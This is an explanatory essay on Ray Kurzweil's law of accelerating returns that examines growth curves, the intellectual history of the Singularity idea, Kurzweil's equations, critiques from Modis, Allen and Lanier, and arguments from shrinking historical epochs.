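# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the historical case that technological change is speeding up

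## What it means to say that technological change is speeding up

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology advances at an ever faster rate because each advance supplies tools for making the next. He holds that biological evolution sped up in the same way before technology did. He expects the process to lead, in the mid-2040s, to what he calls the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

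One can believe that technological change is speeding up without accepting Kurzweil's explanation. Some people infer the acceleration from the lengths of historical epochs, since foraging lasted far longer than farming, and farming far longer than industry has so far. Others rely on estimates of the energy people have used since the Ice Age, especially those by the historian Ian Morris. Critics reply that fast growth tends to run into limits, or that electric light, clean water and the railway changed people's lives at least as much as anything invented since.

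A good part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "speeding up" itself, which people use for at least four different claims.

### Four claims in one phrase

The weakest claim is that technology improves by larger amounts over time. This is true of anything that grows by a constant percentage, such as a savings account. At 3 percent a year, an output of 100 gains 3 and an output of 1,000 gains 30. The yearly gain increases even though the growth rate stays the same, so evidence that a technology has grown exponentially is not evidence that its growth rate has risen.

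A much stronger claim is that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink. An economy that once took a century to double and now takes thirty years has sped up in this sense. Showing this requires measurements of the same quantity over a long period, and for most of history nobody took them.

Other people mean that major changes come at shorter and shorter intervals. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, found both usages in the literature: some writers mean the growth rate of a quantity such as computations per dollar, while others mean milestones that come closer together, as in the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of evolution from the first complex cells to *Homo sapiens*. Milestones have no natural unit, so the same history can show acceleration or a steady pace, depending on what counts as one milestone. If a quantity doubles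 every thirty years and each doubling counts, the milestones are always thirty years apart. If each added unit counts instead, the step from 1 to 2 takes thirty years, the step from 2 to 3 about seventeen and a half, and the step from 3 to 4 about twelve and a half.

Another claim is that people now live through more change than their ancestors did. If people notice proportional change, a constant growth rate is not enough to support this claim. With a doubling every thirty years, anyone who lives to sixty sees a fourfold increase, regardless of when they were born. People see a larger increase only if the growth rate rises or they live longer. The change must also affect their lives. A chip a thousand times faster than the last one may not change how someone cooks, so a graph of computing power is not enough to show whether daily life is changing faster.

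### Five shapes of growth

A numerical example makes it easier to distinguish amounts from percentages. Each quantity below starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 30, and t is the number of years since the start.

| Shape | Formula | Year 0 | Year 15 | Year 30 | Year 45 | Year 60 | Year 90 | Year 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t/30 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Exponential | 2^(t/30) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
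| Double exponential | 2^(2^(t/30) − 1) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.55 | 8 | 128 | 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 60/(60 − t) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| S-shaped | 10/(1 + 9 × (2/3)^(t/15)) | 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 2.73 | 3.60 | 5.59 | 8.65 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps the percentage fixed, here at about 2.3 percent a year. In the double exponential case, the percentage starts lower, at 1.6, and doubles every thirty years. The result is enormous by year 150 but remains finite at every date.

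In hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. If the rate is about 1.7 percent a year when the quantity is 1, it is 3.3 percent at 2 and 6.7 percent at 4. The first doubling takes thirty years, the next fifteen, and the next seven and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into sixty years. At year 60 the formula has no finite value, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No physical quantity can follow the curve to that point, so a hyperbolic trend in historical data must break before a particular date.

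The S-shaped (or logistic) curve begins almost exponentially, adds the most each year around its midpoint, here near year 81, and then flattens toward a ceiling of 10. The ceiling is the hardest part to estimate while growth is still under way. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an example from Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent much of his career fitting such curves and is Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent of the population, based on adoption figures from the early 2000s. In the United States it now stands at about 92 percent and is still rising. A ceiling does exist, since no share of a population can pass 100 percent, but Modis's estimate, which he had offered as notional, was too low.

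What strikes me-too readers of such tables least is how similar the left-hand columns are.

At year 15 the five values range only from 1.33 to 1.50, so they would be hard to distinguish with a measurement error of 10 percent. Estimates of output or energy use in the ancient world have far larger errors. People who dispute which curve fits the past therefore tend to rely on a few recent data points or on a theory of what drives the growth.

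Logarithmic plots make these patterns of growth easier to tell apart. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. With a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary years along the bottom, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the percentage rate. Linear growth gradually flattens, and an S-curve starts out nearly straight and then levels off. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth both bend upward, and the hyperbola becomes vertical at a finite date. The percentage rate has risen only if the curve bends upward, because a straight line, however steep, means a constant rate.

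A chart with two logarithmic axes needs a chosen date from which to count time, because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero. If the years run forward from that date, a straight line means growth as a fixed power of time, such as its square, and exponential growth bends upward. Charts of the very long run usually count backward from the present or from some expected end date, and give the stretch from a million to 100,000 years ago the same width as the stretch from ten years ago to one. On such a chart, a hyperbola is a straight line if the count starts from the date at which it reaches infinity. The same exponential growth that bends upward on a forward count climbs steeply here and then levels off as it nears the date the count starts from, even though its growth rate is constant.

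### From coal to the Singularity

The idea that progress follows a law of acceleration is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, proposed to measure progress by coal. By his rough reckoning, the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A steamer crossing the Atlantic in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

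Adams had no figures for the years before 1820. He suggested a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, carried the same rate back to 1400 for convenience, and remarked that the period hardly mattered "until the acceleration itself is admitted." The measured part of his law is therefore a few decades of growth at a constant percentage, and the rise in that percentage comes entirely from his guesses about earlier centuries. He nonetheless projected the trend forward and concluded that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power." Ten more doublings would have multiplied the coal power of 1900 by about a thousand, but it grew far less than that.

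Adams went further in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History," included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases, like the ice, water and steam of chemistry, and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit would fall around 2025.

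Adams's result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the square root of three centuries is 1.73 centuries, which would extend the electric phase to 2073. Repeated square roots also approach 1, not zero, so phases measured in years would settle at about a year each and continue indefinitely. Adams said he was guessing for amusement, and he allowed that the current of thought might stop flowing, in the long stationary period that the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen.

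The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology," which seemed to be heading toward an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The only record of the conversation is that one sentence, which contains no curve or date, and Ulam did not make clear which of the two men used the phrase.

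The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. The earliest example in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* comes from a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He was partly complaining that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

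A decade later, Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that machines could bring a jump in speed comparable to the one from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials faster still could then design their own successors on a shorter timescale. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design.

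Vinge thought that von Neumann was still talking about "normal progress." For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and the twentieth century's acceleration was mainly a reason to expect it soon. Kurzweil joined the two ideas. He named the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), made it the foundation of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and defended it again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Fisher and Severini write that, in his version, the acceleration began with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, well before life, and its next stage is the fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

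Eden concluded that careful accounts of the Singularity combine acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history, and that the metaphor comes from black holes rather than mathematical infinities. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones in the growth of complexity. Evidence that change has sped up is therefore relevant to the Singularity but not enough to establish it.

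### Why AI forecasters argue about it

Fisher and Severini trace many disagreements about AI's future to disagreements about the history of technology. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) to remake society, from skeptics, who doubt that AI will do so. Members of each camp differ in how sure they are. Vinge and Kurzweil treated the transformation as inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

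On their account, anyone with a view on the matter has answered three questions, knowingly or not: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly forecast, and what path technological development takes. On the third, they argue that new ideas remove bottlenecks while a more complex world creates new ones. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next one easier, producing the runaway growth that Kurzweil predicts. The choice of forecasting horizon also matters a great deal. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

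Fisher and Severini also suspect that the old Singularity literature shapes forecasts that seem independent of it. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's extrapolations and used surveys of experts instead. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and people who take AGI seriously are more likely to respond. That is a fair objection to the sample, but it doesn't show where the respondents got their predicted dates, and Fisher and Severini are conjecturing about that too.

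They add that such questions may never be fully answerable, which seems too pessimistic for growth rates, because some of the relevant quantities are on record. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, that spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these trends increase what the report calls effective compute roughly tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade if they last.

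It is unclear how quickly AI abilities improve as compute grows exponentially. They grow linearly if each equal gain in ability takes a tenfold increase in compute, and exponentially if ability is proportional to compute. If AI systems also speed up the research that improves them, growth could become hyperbolic for a while. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect frictions to turn it into an S-curve well before it approaches infinity, but they do not know when those frictions would take hold. Historical cases provide evidence about how long such feedback has lasted elsewhere.

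The question has practical consequences for people who work on AI safety. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) find it plausible, based on economic growth models, that automated research will yield more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which will do still more research. Developers would then have very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond, so Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take over part of the safety work. They also assume that AI abilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, but they place no limit on how fast those abilities may grow each year. A developer who runs safety tests after every doubling of those inputs could still run each test, but might have weeks between tests instead of months.

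## Kurzweil's theory of why progress accelerates

Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so a faster computer can shorten the work on its successor. Kurzweil thinks that such loops drive all technological progress. He set out the theory as a short list of propositions in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and repeated most of them almost word for word in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004).

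### The law, step by step

Kurzweil's list begins with feedback, in which people use the more capable methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, Kurzweil wrote, they used workstations that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the result. He makes the same claim about living things, with DNA as an early tool.

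In Kurzweil's theory, "order" accumulates along the way. He defines it as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a stock-trading program. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. Replacing several complicated theories with one simple theory adds order, even though the simple theory is shorter. Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so nobody can use his definition to compare the order in a steam engine with the order in an eye.

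In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and some of that money pays for further improvement. He uses this to explain why the growth rate itself seems to rise in computing. By his figures, the price-performance of computing doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2000.

Kurzweil argues that technology keeps improving exponentially as one method, or paradigm, replaces another. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, and as it levels off, companies put research money into a replacement that often already works in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which had a strong market in portable radios by about 1960, replaced them. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes,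 separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of flat circuits to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

Much of the theory depends on a new paradigm arriving in time. The prospect of profit gives people a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone will find it soon enough. Kurzweil argued that evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing stock of tools and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but thought the limit would not constrain progress for a century or more.

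Fisher and Severini think he goes further and treats the growth of order as the purpose of the universe, which would make the next paradigm more or less inevitable. Kurzweil has denied part of this. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that nothing about the future was inevitable except that evolution would continue at its exponential pace, which is the claim his critics dispute.

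### What the equations assume

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expresses the tool feedback in two equations. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c1 and c2 are constants.

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge (W), and the knowledge gained each year is proportional to computing power. Together, these two relationships give dW/dt = c1·c2·W, whose solution is W = W0·exp(c1·c2·t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, and so does computing power.

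So better tools produce exponential growth here, but the growth rate does not rise. Even this result requires the yearly gain to be exactly proportional to knowledge, W. Suppose the gain is proportional to W^a, and knowledge starts out growing at 7 percent a year. After 143 years, knowledge has grown about 1,000-fold if a is 0.9 and 22,000-fold if a is 1. If a is 1.1, it has become infinite. Kurzweil gives no measurement of W, so one can't tell from his equations whether the true exponent is above or below 1.

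To make the growth rate rise, he adds the resources spent on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c3·exp(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·exp(c4·t)·W

The solution is W = W0·exp((c1·c2·c3/c4)·exp(c4·t)), a double exponential, where W0 is now a constant somewhat smaller than the initial level of knowledge. The percentage growth rate of knowledge rises exactly as fast as spending does. If spending stops growing, the growth rate stays constant and knowledge follows an ordinary exponential. The 2001 essay made the same assumptions but printed a formula whose exponent is proportional to t². The growth rate in that formula rises linearly, so the formula isn't a double exponential, although Kurzweil called it one. The appendix corrects the error.

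A more serious problem with N, the spending term, is that it rises at a fixed rate regardless of how much computers improve, whereas Kurzweil says spending rises because computers get better. If spending were proportional to computing power, V, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge, W, would become infinite at a finite date. The same would happen if spending rose with any positive power of V, however small. The equation gives a double exponential only because it leaves out the feedback that Kurzweil describes in words.

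Kurzweil's appendix shows that if knowledge, W, grows according to dW/dt = W^a, it reaches a mathematical singularity whenever a is above 1. The same happens if the yearly gain in knowledge is exponential in W. He gives a reason to take such models seriously, which is that independent innovations multiply each other's effects, making simple proportionality a conservative assumption. He still rejects the singularity because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. He instead proposes a weaker feedback, by analogy with networks. If a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, a similar term for knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which again produces a double exponential.

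| Assumption about yearly gains in knowledge | Result | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to W^a, with a below 1 | Eventually a fixed power of time, t^(1/(1 − a)) | Slower than exponential |
| Proportional to W | exp(c·t) | Exponential |
| Proportional to W times exponentially growing resources | exp(k·exp(c·t)) | Double exponential |
| W + W·ln W | exp(exp(t) − 1), if W starts at 1 | Double exponential |
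| W^a, with a above 1 | Proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a − 1)) | Hyperbolic if a is 2, and infinite at date T in every case |

Small changes in the assumptions therefore lead to very different futures. The theory of feedback doesn't establish which assumptions are right, so Kurzweil chooses among them using physics and his charts of past computers.

His choice also means that the Singularity is not a point on the curve. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil told the writer Kevin Kelly that he means something like a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past. He therefore can't get his date of the mid-2040s from the shape of the curve alone, and must also judge how much computing power it takes to transform human life.

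### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, rests on much simpler arithmetic. He holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Most people expect only 100 years of progress, he says, because they assume the current pace will continue. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so even experts who have lived through an acceleration tend to make this mistake.

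Kurzweil used the same reasoning on a panel where a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they were a hundred years of progress away, but replied that this would take only 25 calendar years because the rate of progress doubles every decade. He told the story in 2001, so his estimate implies a date of about 2026. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects nanotechnology to mature during the 2030s.

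One can reproduce both figures by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. The ten decades of the century then run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate of 2000. Ten years at each of these rates add up to 20,460 years of progress. In the first 25 years, the two full decades contribute 20 and 40 years, and the next five years contribute another 40, which makes 100. The same method gives the twentieth century about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, as Kurzweil wrote in 2004 and 2005. (The 2001 essay has 25.)

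This method overstates the total, because a rate that doubles over a decade stays below its final value until the decade ends. With smooth compounding, the century's progress is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years, and the first hundred years of progress take about 30 calendar years. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also wrote that the next twenty years of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Crediting each decade with its final rate gives 10 and 5 years, and smooth compounding gives about 12.5 and 6.5.

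None of this matters much to his argument. His claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth holds under either method, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. The assumed doubling time matters far more. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, smooth compounding gives the century about 900 years of progress.

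A year of progress is harder to define. Kurzweil equates the rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, and in 2004 he illustrated it with the time an invention takes to spread, which was about a century for the printing press and a few years for the cell phone. He also writes that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than all of the nineteenth, but he doesn't say how he measured either.

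The answer depends enormously on the unit of progress. If the unit is a doubling of computing power per dollar, the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers has the number of doublings per year rising 3.4-fold in a century, far less than 1,024-fold. By that measure, the twenty-first century will contain about 196 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If progress is instead measured by the added calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, the same curve gives about 10^49 years. Kurzweil therefore did not derive the figure of 20,000 from his computing data, and it needs separate support.

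A ten-year doubling also implies that half of the twentieth century's progress came in the 1990s and only 3 percent came between 1900 and 1950, a period that brought the airplane, broadcast radio, penicillin and the nuclear reactor. That division might be plausible if progress means information processing, but it is very hard to believe for technology in general or for how much people's lives changed.

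### Do exponentials last?

Modis thinks Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass and slow down as it runs short. Early on, the remaining growth hardly changes, so the curve looks exponential.

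Modis then tries to estimate how much growth is left. An exponential exceeds its matching S-curve by 15 percent once the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and he thinks most people would notice the difference by then. A trend that still looks exponential at that point can therefore grow only about sevenfold more. Modis also considers Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth begins to have obvious effects. He points out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. But if "knee" means the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously, he places it between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. By his estimate, at most a 14-fold increase would then remain, too little for a Singularity.

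Modis's argument is weakest where it generalizes from three cases to a rule. A technology can affect society long before it nears its ceiling, and computing seems to have done so. Kurzweil announced the knee in 2005, and according to his 2024 figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. Modis had applied his limit to any variable that might contribute to a Singularity, so the rule clearly failed here, even though his separate forecast for transistors per chip concerned a narrower quantity.

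Modis's forecasts of Internet use had a similar problem. He set a ceiling of 72 percent for the United States, which proved too low, and expected the European Union to stay near 67 percent and the rest of the world to rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years. He thought a new S-curve could begin after a decade or so of slow growth, as poorer countries built the necessary infrastructure. That doesn't excuse his estimate for the United States, which already had the infrastructure.

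Kurzweil's main reply to the S-curve objection is that it applies to single paradigms, while innovation continues the overall trend from one paradigm to the next. Modis answers that a cascade of S-curves usually lies within a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small curves are longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. The faster and faster replacement of paradigms, which Kurzweil reads as acceleration, would then be a sign that the whole process is nearing its limit.

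Kurzweil and Modis can each reconcile their theory with almost any result. When growth slows, Kurzweil can say that the next paradigm has yet to arrive, and when it resumes, Modis can draw a larger envelope curve. Modis reports that Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate ceiling but places it after the Singularity, when it would make no practical difference. Their dispute is then about how far each technology is from its limits, which can't be determined from the shape of a curve that is still rising.

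### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Progress could slow because the problems get harder, as well as because resources run out. In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near," published in *Technology Review*, that science faces a "complexity brake." Their main example, which The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, is the brain. The more closely researchers look at it, the more variation they find among neurons and the harder its structure becomes to understand.

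Allen and Greaves granted that computers might become powerful enough for human-level AI, but doubted that the software would be ready by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways to produce that software: understanding the brain scientifically, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. They saw too little progress on any of them, and thought that science advances irregularly instead of speeding up exponentially. They also thought that copying the brain would still require understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

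In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. According to the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he replied to their warning that such laws work until they don't by saying that they were confusing individual paradigms with the overall trend. He gives the same reply to the S-curve objection, and it does not answer the complexity brake argument. A new paradigm helps if the old method has reached its limit, but it may not help if each advance makes the remaining problems harder under every method.

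Kurzweil has a better answer about the brain, which he had already given to Lanier in 2001. With repetitions removed, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. The brain's design must therefore be fairly compact, with much of its detail coming from random wiring that experience then organizes. This limits how much information a designer would have to supply, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, since a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated.

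AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to evaluate their claims. Even if progress is slow and has far to go, it could still reach its goal by a given date, and judging that takes comparable measurements of past advances. Events have since gone against Allen and Greaves's doubts about building AI from scratch. By 2024, as Kurzweil notes in his latest book, AI systems were writing essays and passing bar exams. He credits such breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. In 2001 he had called copying the brain's design the most compelling route to intelligent software, so these advances support his optimism more than they support the route he favored.

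The complexity brake remains important as a general idea, and it fits easily into Kurzweil's equations. If problems get harder as knowledge grows, the exponent a falls below 1, and feedback from better tools alone produces slower than exponential growth. But knowledge can still grow at a steady percentage rate if spending rises exponentially, because the extra money makes up for the harder problems. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore compatible both with Kurzweil's account, in which better tools sustain the growth, and with one in which each step requires more spending than the last. Telling the two apart requires comparing the improvement with the research effort behind it.

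### Lanier on choosing the points

After speaking at the same event as Kurzweil, Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil's slides put mechanical calculators and silicon chips on one line, and the Cambrian explosion and modern inventions on another. Lanier wrote that a pessimist with the same freedom could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration is winding down.

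Lanier also thought that real exponentials tend to be local and temporary. An arms race made dinosaurs larger and larger, but extrapolating that trend would have predicted dinosaurs tall enough to touch the moon. His other example came from his childhood. One could plot the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the later liberation movements as an accelerating expansion of moral concern, with a singularity in about 1969. Those events were real too, but the singularity did not occur.

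Kurzweil replied that his trends become clearer as he adds more points. He wrote that nobody will find a calculating machine from 1901 that offers better value than one from 2001, so he could hardly have produced the trend by leaving such machines out. He rejected the comparison with dinosaurs, arguing that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance always helps a technology.

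This is a good defense of the computing charts, where each point is a machine with a price and a speed. It doesn't work for the history of paradigm shifts, which have no natural unit. Adding more events there only adds more decisions about what counts as one step.

Kurzweil also had to explain why some technologies were not accelerating. He granted Lanier that transportation was at the top of an S-curve, but said that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. He argued that transport had stalled partly because communication now met many of the needs that travel once did, and he expected virtual reality to meet more of them. That may be true of business meetings, but it is less convincing for food, building materials and people who need to reach a hospital. And if Kurzweil can excuse any slow technology by pointing to a faster substitute, it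 is hard to find a case that would count against his law.

### The 2024 version

The concession about transportation fits poorly with the 2001 essay, in which Kurzweil wrote that the law applies to "all of technology" and can be measured most precisely in information technologies. Computing charts are also evidence about medicine, housing and transport if the law is that general, but not if it covers information alone.

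The introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* states the law in a form much closer to the narrow version. Kurzweil writes that "information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper" because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This version is about the cost of information technologies, which can be measured, rather than an overall rate of progress. The one-sentence law also no longer mentions a second level of exponential growth. Kurzweil describes the long-run trend in computing power per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate.

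Kurzweil's recent figures suggest that computing has kept getting cheaper rapidly, but that the rate of improvement has not kept rising. The double exponential in the 2005 appendix implies that computing power per dollar should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The 2024 book gives an 11,200-fold increase, about a twentieth of that. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

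Kurzweil has narrowed his statement of the law but not his conclusions. In the 2024 book, he still describes six epochs, from the Big Bang to a universe saturated with intelligence, and still expects the Singularity around 2045. He also says that the law is driving exponential improvement in many measures of human well-being. He argues that the link is cheap computing, which will directly or indirectly enable almost all the coming breakthroughs. In biology, for example, he notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, and that neural networks have begun to make medical discoveries possible.

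That argument is reasonable, but it differs from the 2001 claim. Cheaper computing can greatly speed up drug discovery without shortening clinical trials, and it may have little effect on house prices. How far the gains spread beyond information technology then has to be determined case by case, because it no longer follows from the law.

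## The shortening of epochs from foraging to the information age

One argument for acceleration relies only on how long each epoch has lasted, without a theory of feedback or a chart of computers. People foraged for hundreds of thousands of years and farmed for more than ten thousand. Industry is about two hundred years old, and computers arrived within living memory. If each epoch is much shorter than the one before, the next great change may not be far off.

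### Dates and ratios

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, according to Reuters' *Fossils Found in Morocco May Be Close Homo Sapiens Ancestor* (2026). Farming has no single start date, but some of the earliest evidence comes from southwest Asia. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) dates the domestication of wheat and barley there to between about 9700 and 6000 BCE.

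In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the start of the industrial era about 200 years ago, so 1800 is a reasonable round date. The table starts the information age in 1955, when office and service workers were overtaking manual workers in the United States. It gives lengths in years, counted to 2026.

| Choice of dates | Foraging | Farming | Industry | Information | Foraging ÷ farming | Farming ÷ industry | Industry ÷ information |
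|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging from *Homo sapiens* | 303,000 | 11,500 | 155 | 71 so far | 26 | 74 | 2.2 |
| Foraging from the genus *Homo* | 2,770,000 | 11,500 | 155 | 71 so far | 241 | 74 | 2.2 |
| Farming from domesticated cereals, about 7000 BCE | 306,000 | 8,800 | 155 | 71 so far | 35 | 57 | 2.2 |
| Computing as part of industry | 303,000 | 11,500 | 226 so far | – | 26 | 51 | – |

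Dating foraging from the genus *Homo* makes the first ratio nine times larger. *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* (Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.78-million-year-old *Homo* fossils. The genus is usually estimated to be 2 to 3 million years old, according to *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem*, and researchers still debate which early species belong to it. Neither starting point is clearly right, because earlier apes foraged too, so the length of the foraging epoch depends on which ancestors one counts as people.

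Treating any of these ratios as a law gives strange results. Foraging lasted 26 times as long as farming, and if farming lasts 26 times as long as industry, industry will end around 2240. If foraging is counted from the start of the genus *Homo*, industry should have ended in 1848. An information age one twenty-sixth as long as industry would have ended by 1961. The completed epochs got shorter, but their dates don't give a steady rate of shortening that one could project forward.

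### Toffler, Bell and Lenski

The futurist Alvin Toffler argued explicitly that the epochs were getting shorter. In *The Third Wave* (1980), he wrote that the agricultural wave took thousands of years and the industrial wave only about three hundred. He dated the start of a third wave in the United States to the mid-1950s and thought it would probably be complete in a few decades. On that schedule, it should be over or nearly over by now.

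The sociologist Daniel Bell made a similar division in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), distinguishing pre-industrial, industrial and post-industrial societies by whether most people extract things from nature, manufacture goods, or provide services and handle information. He thought theoretical knowledge had become the main source of innovation. But he doubted that technology was changing people's lives faster than before, and wrote that railways, electricity and the telephone had probably changed lives more than television and computers.

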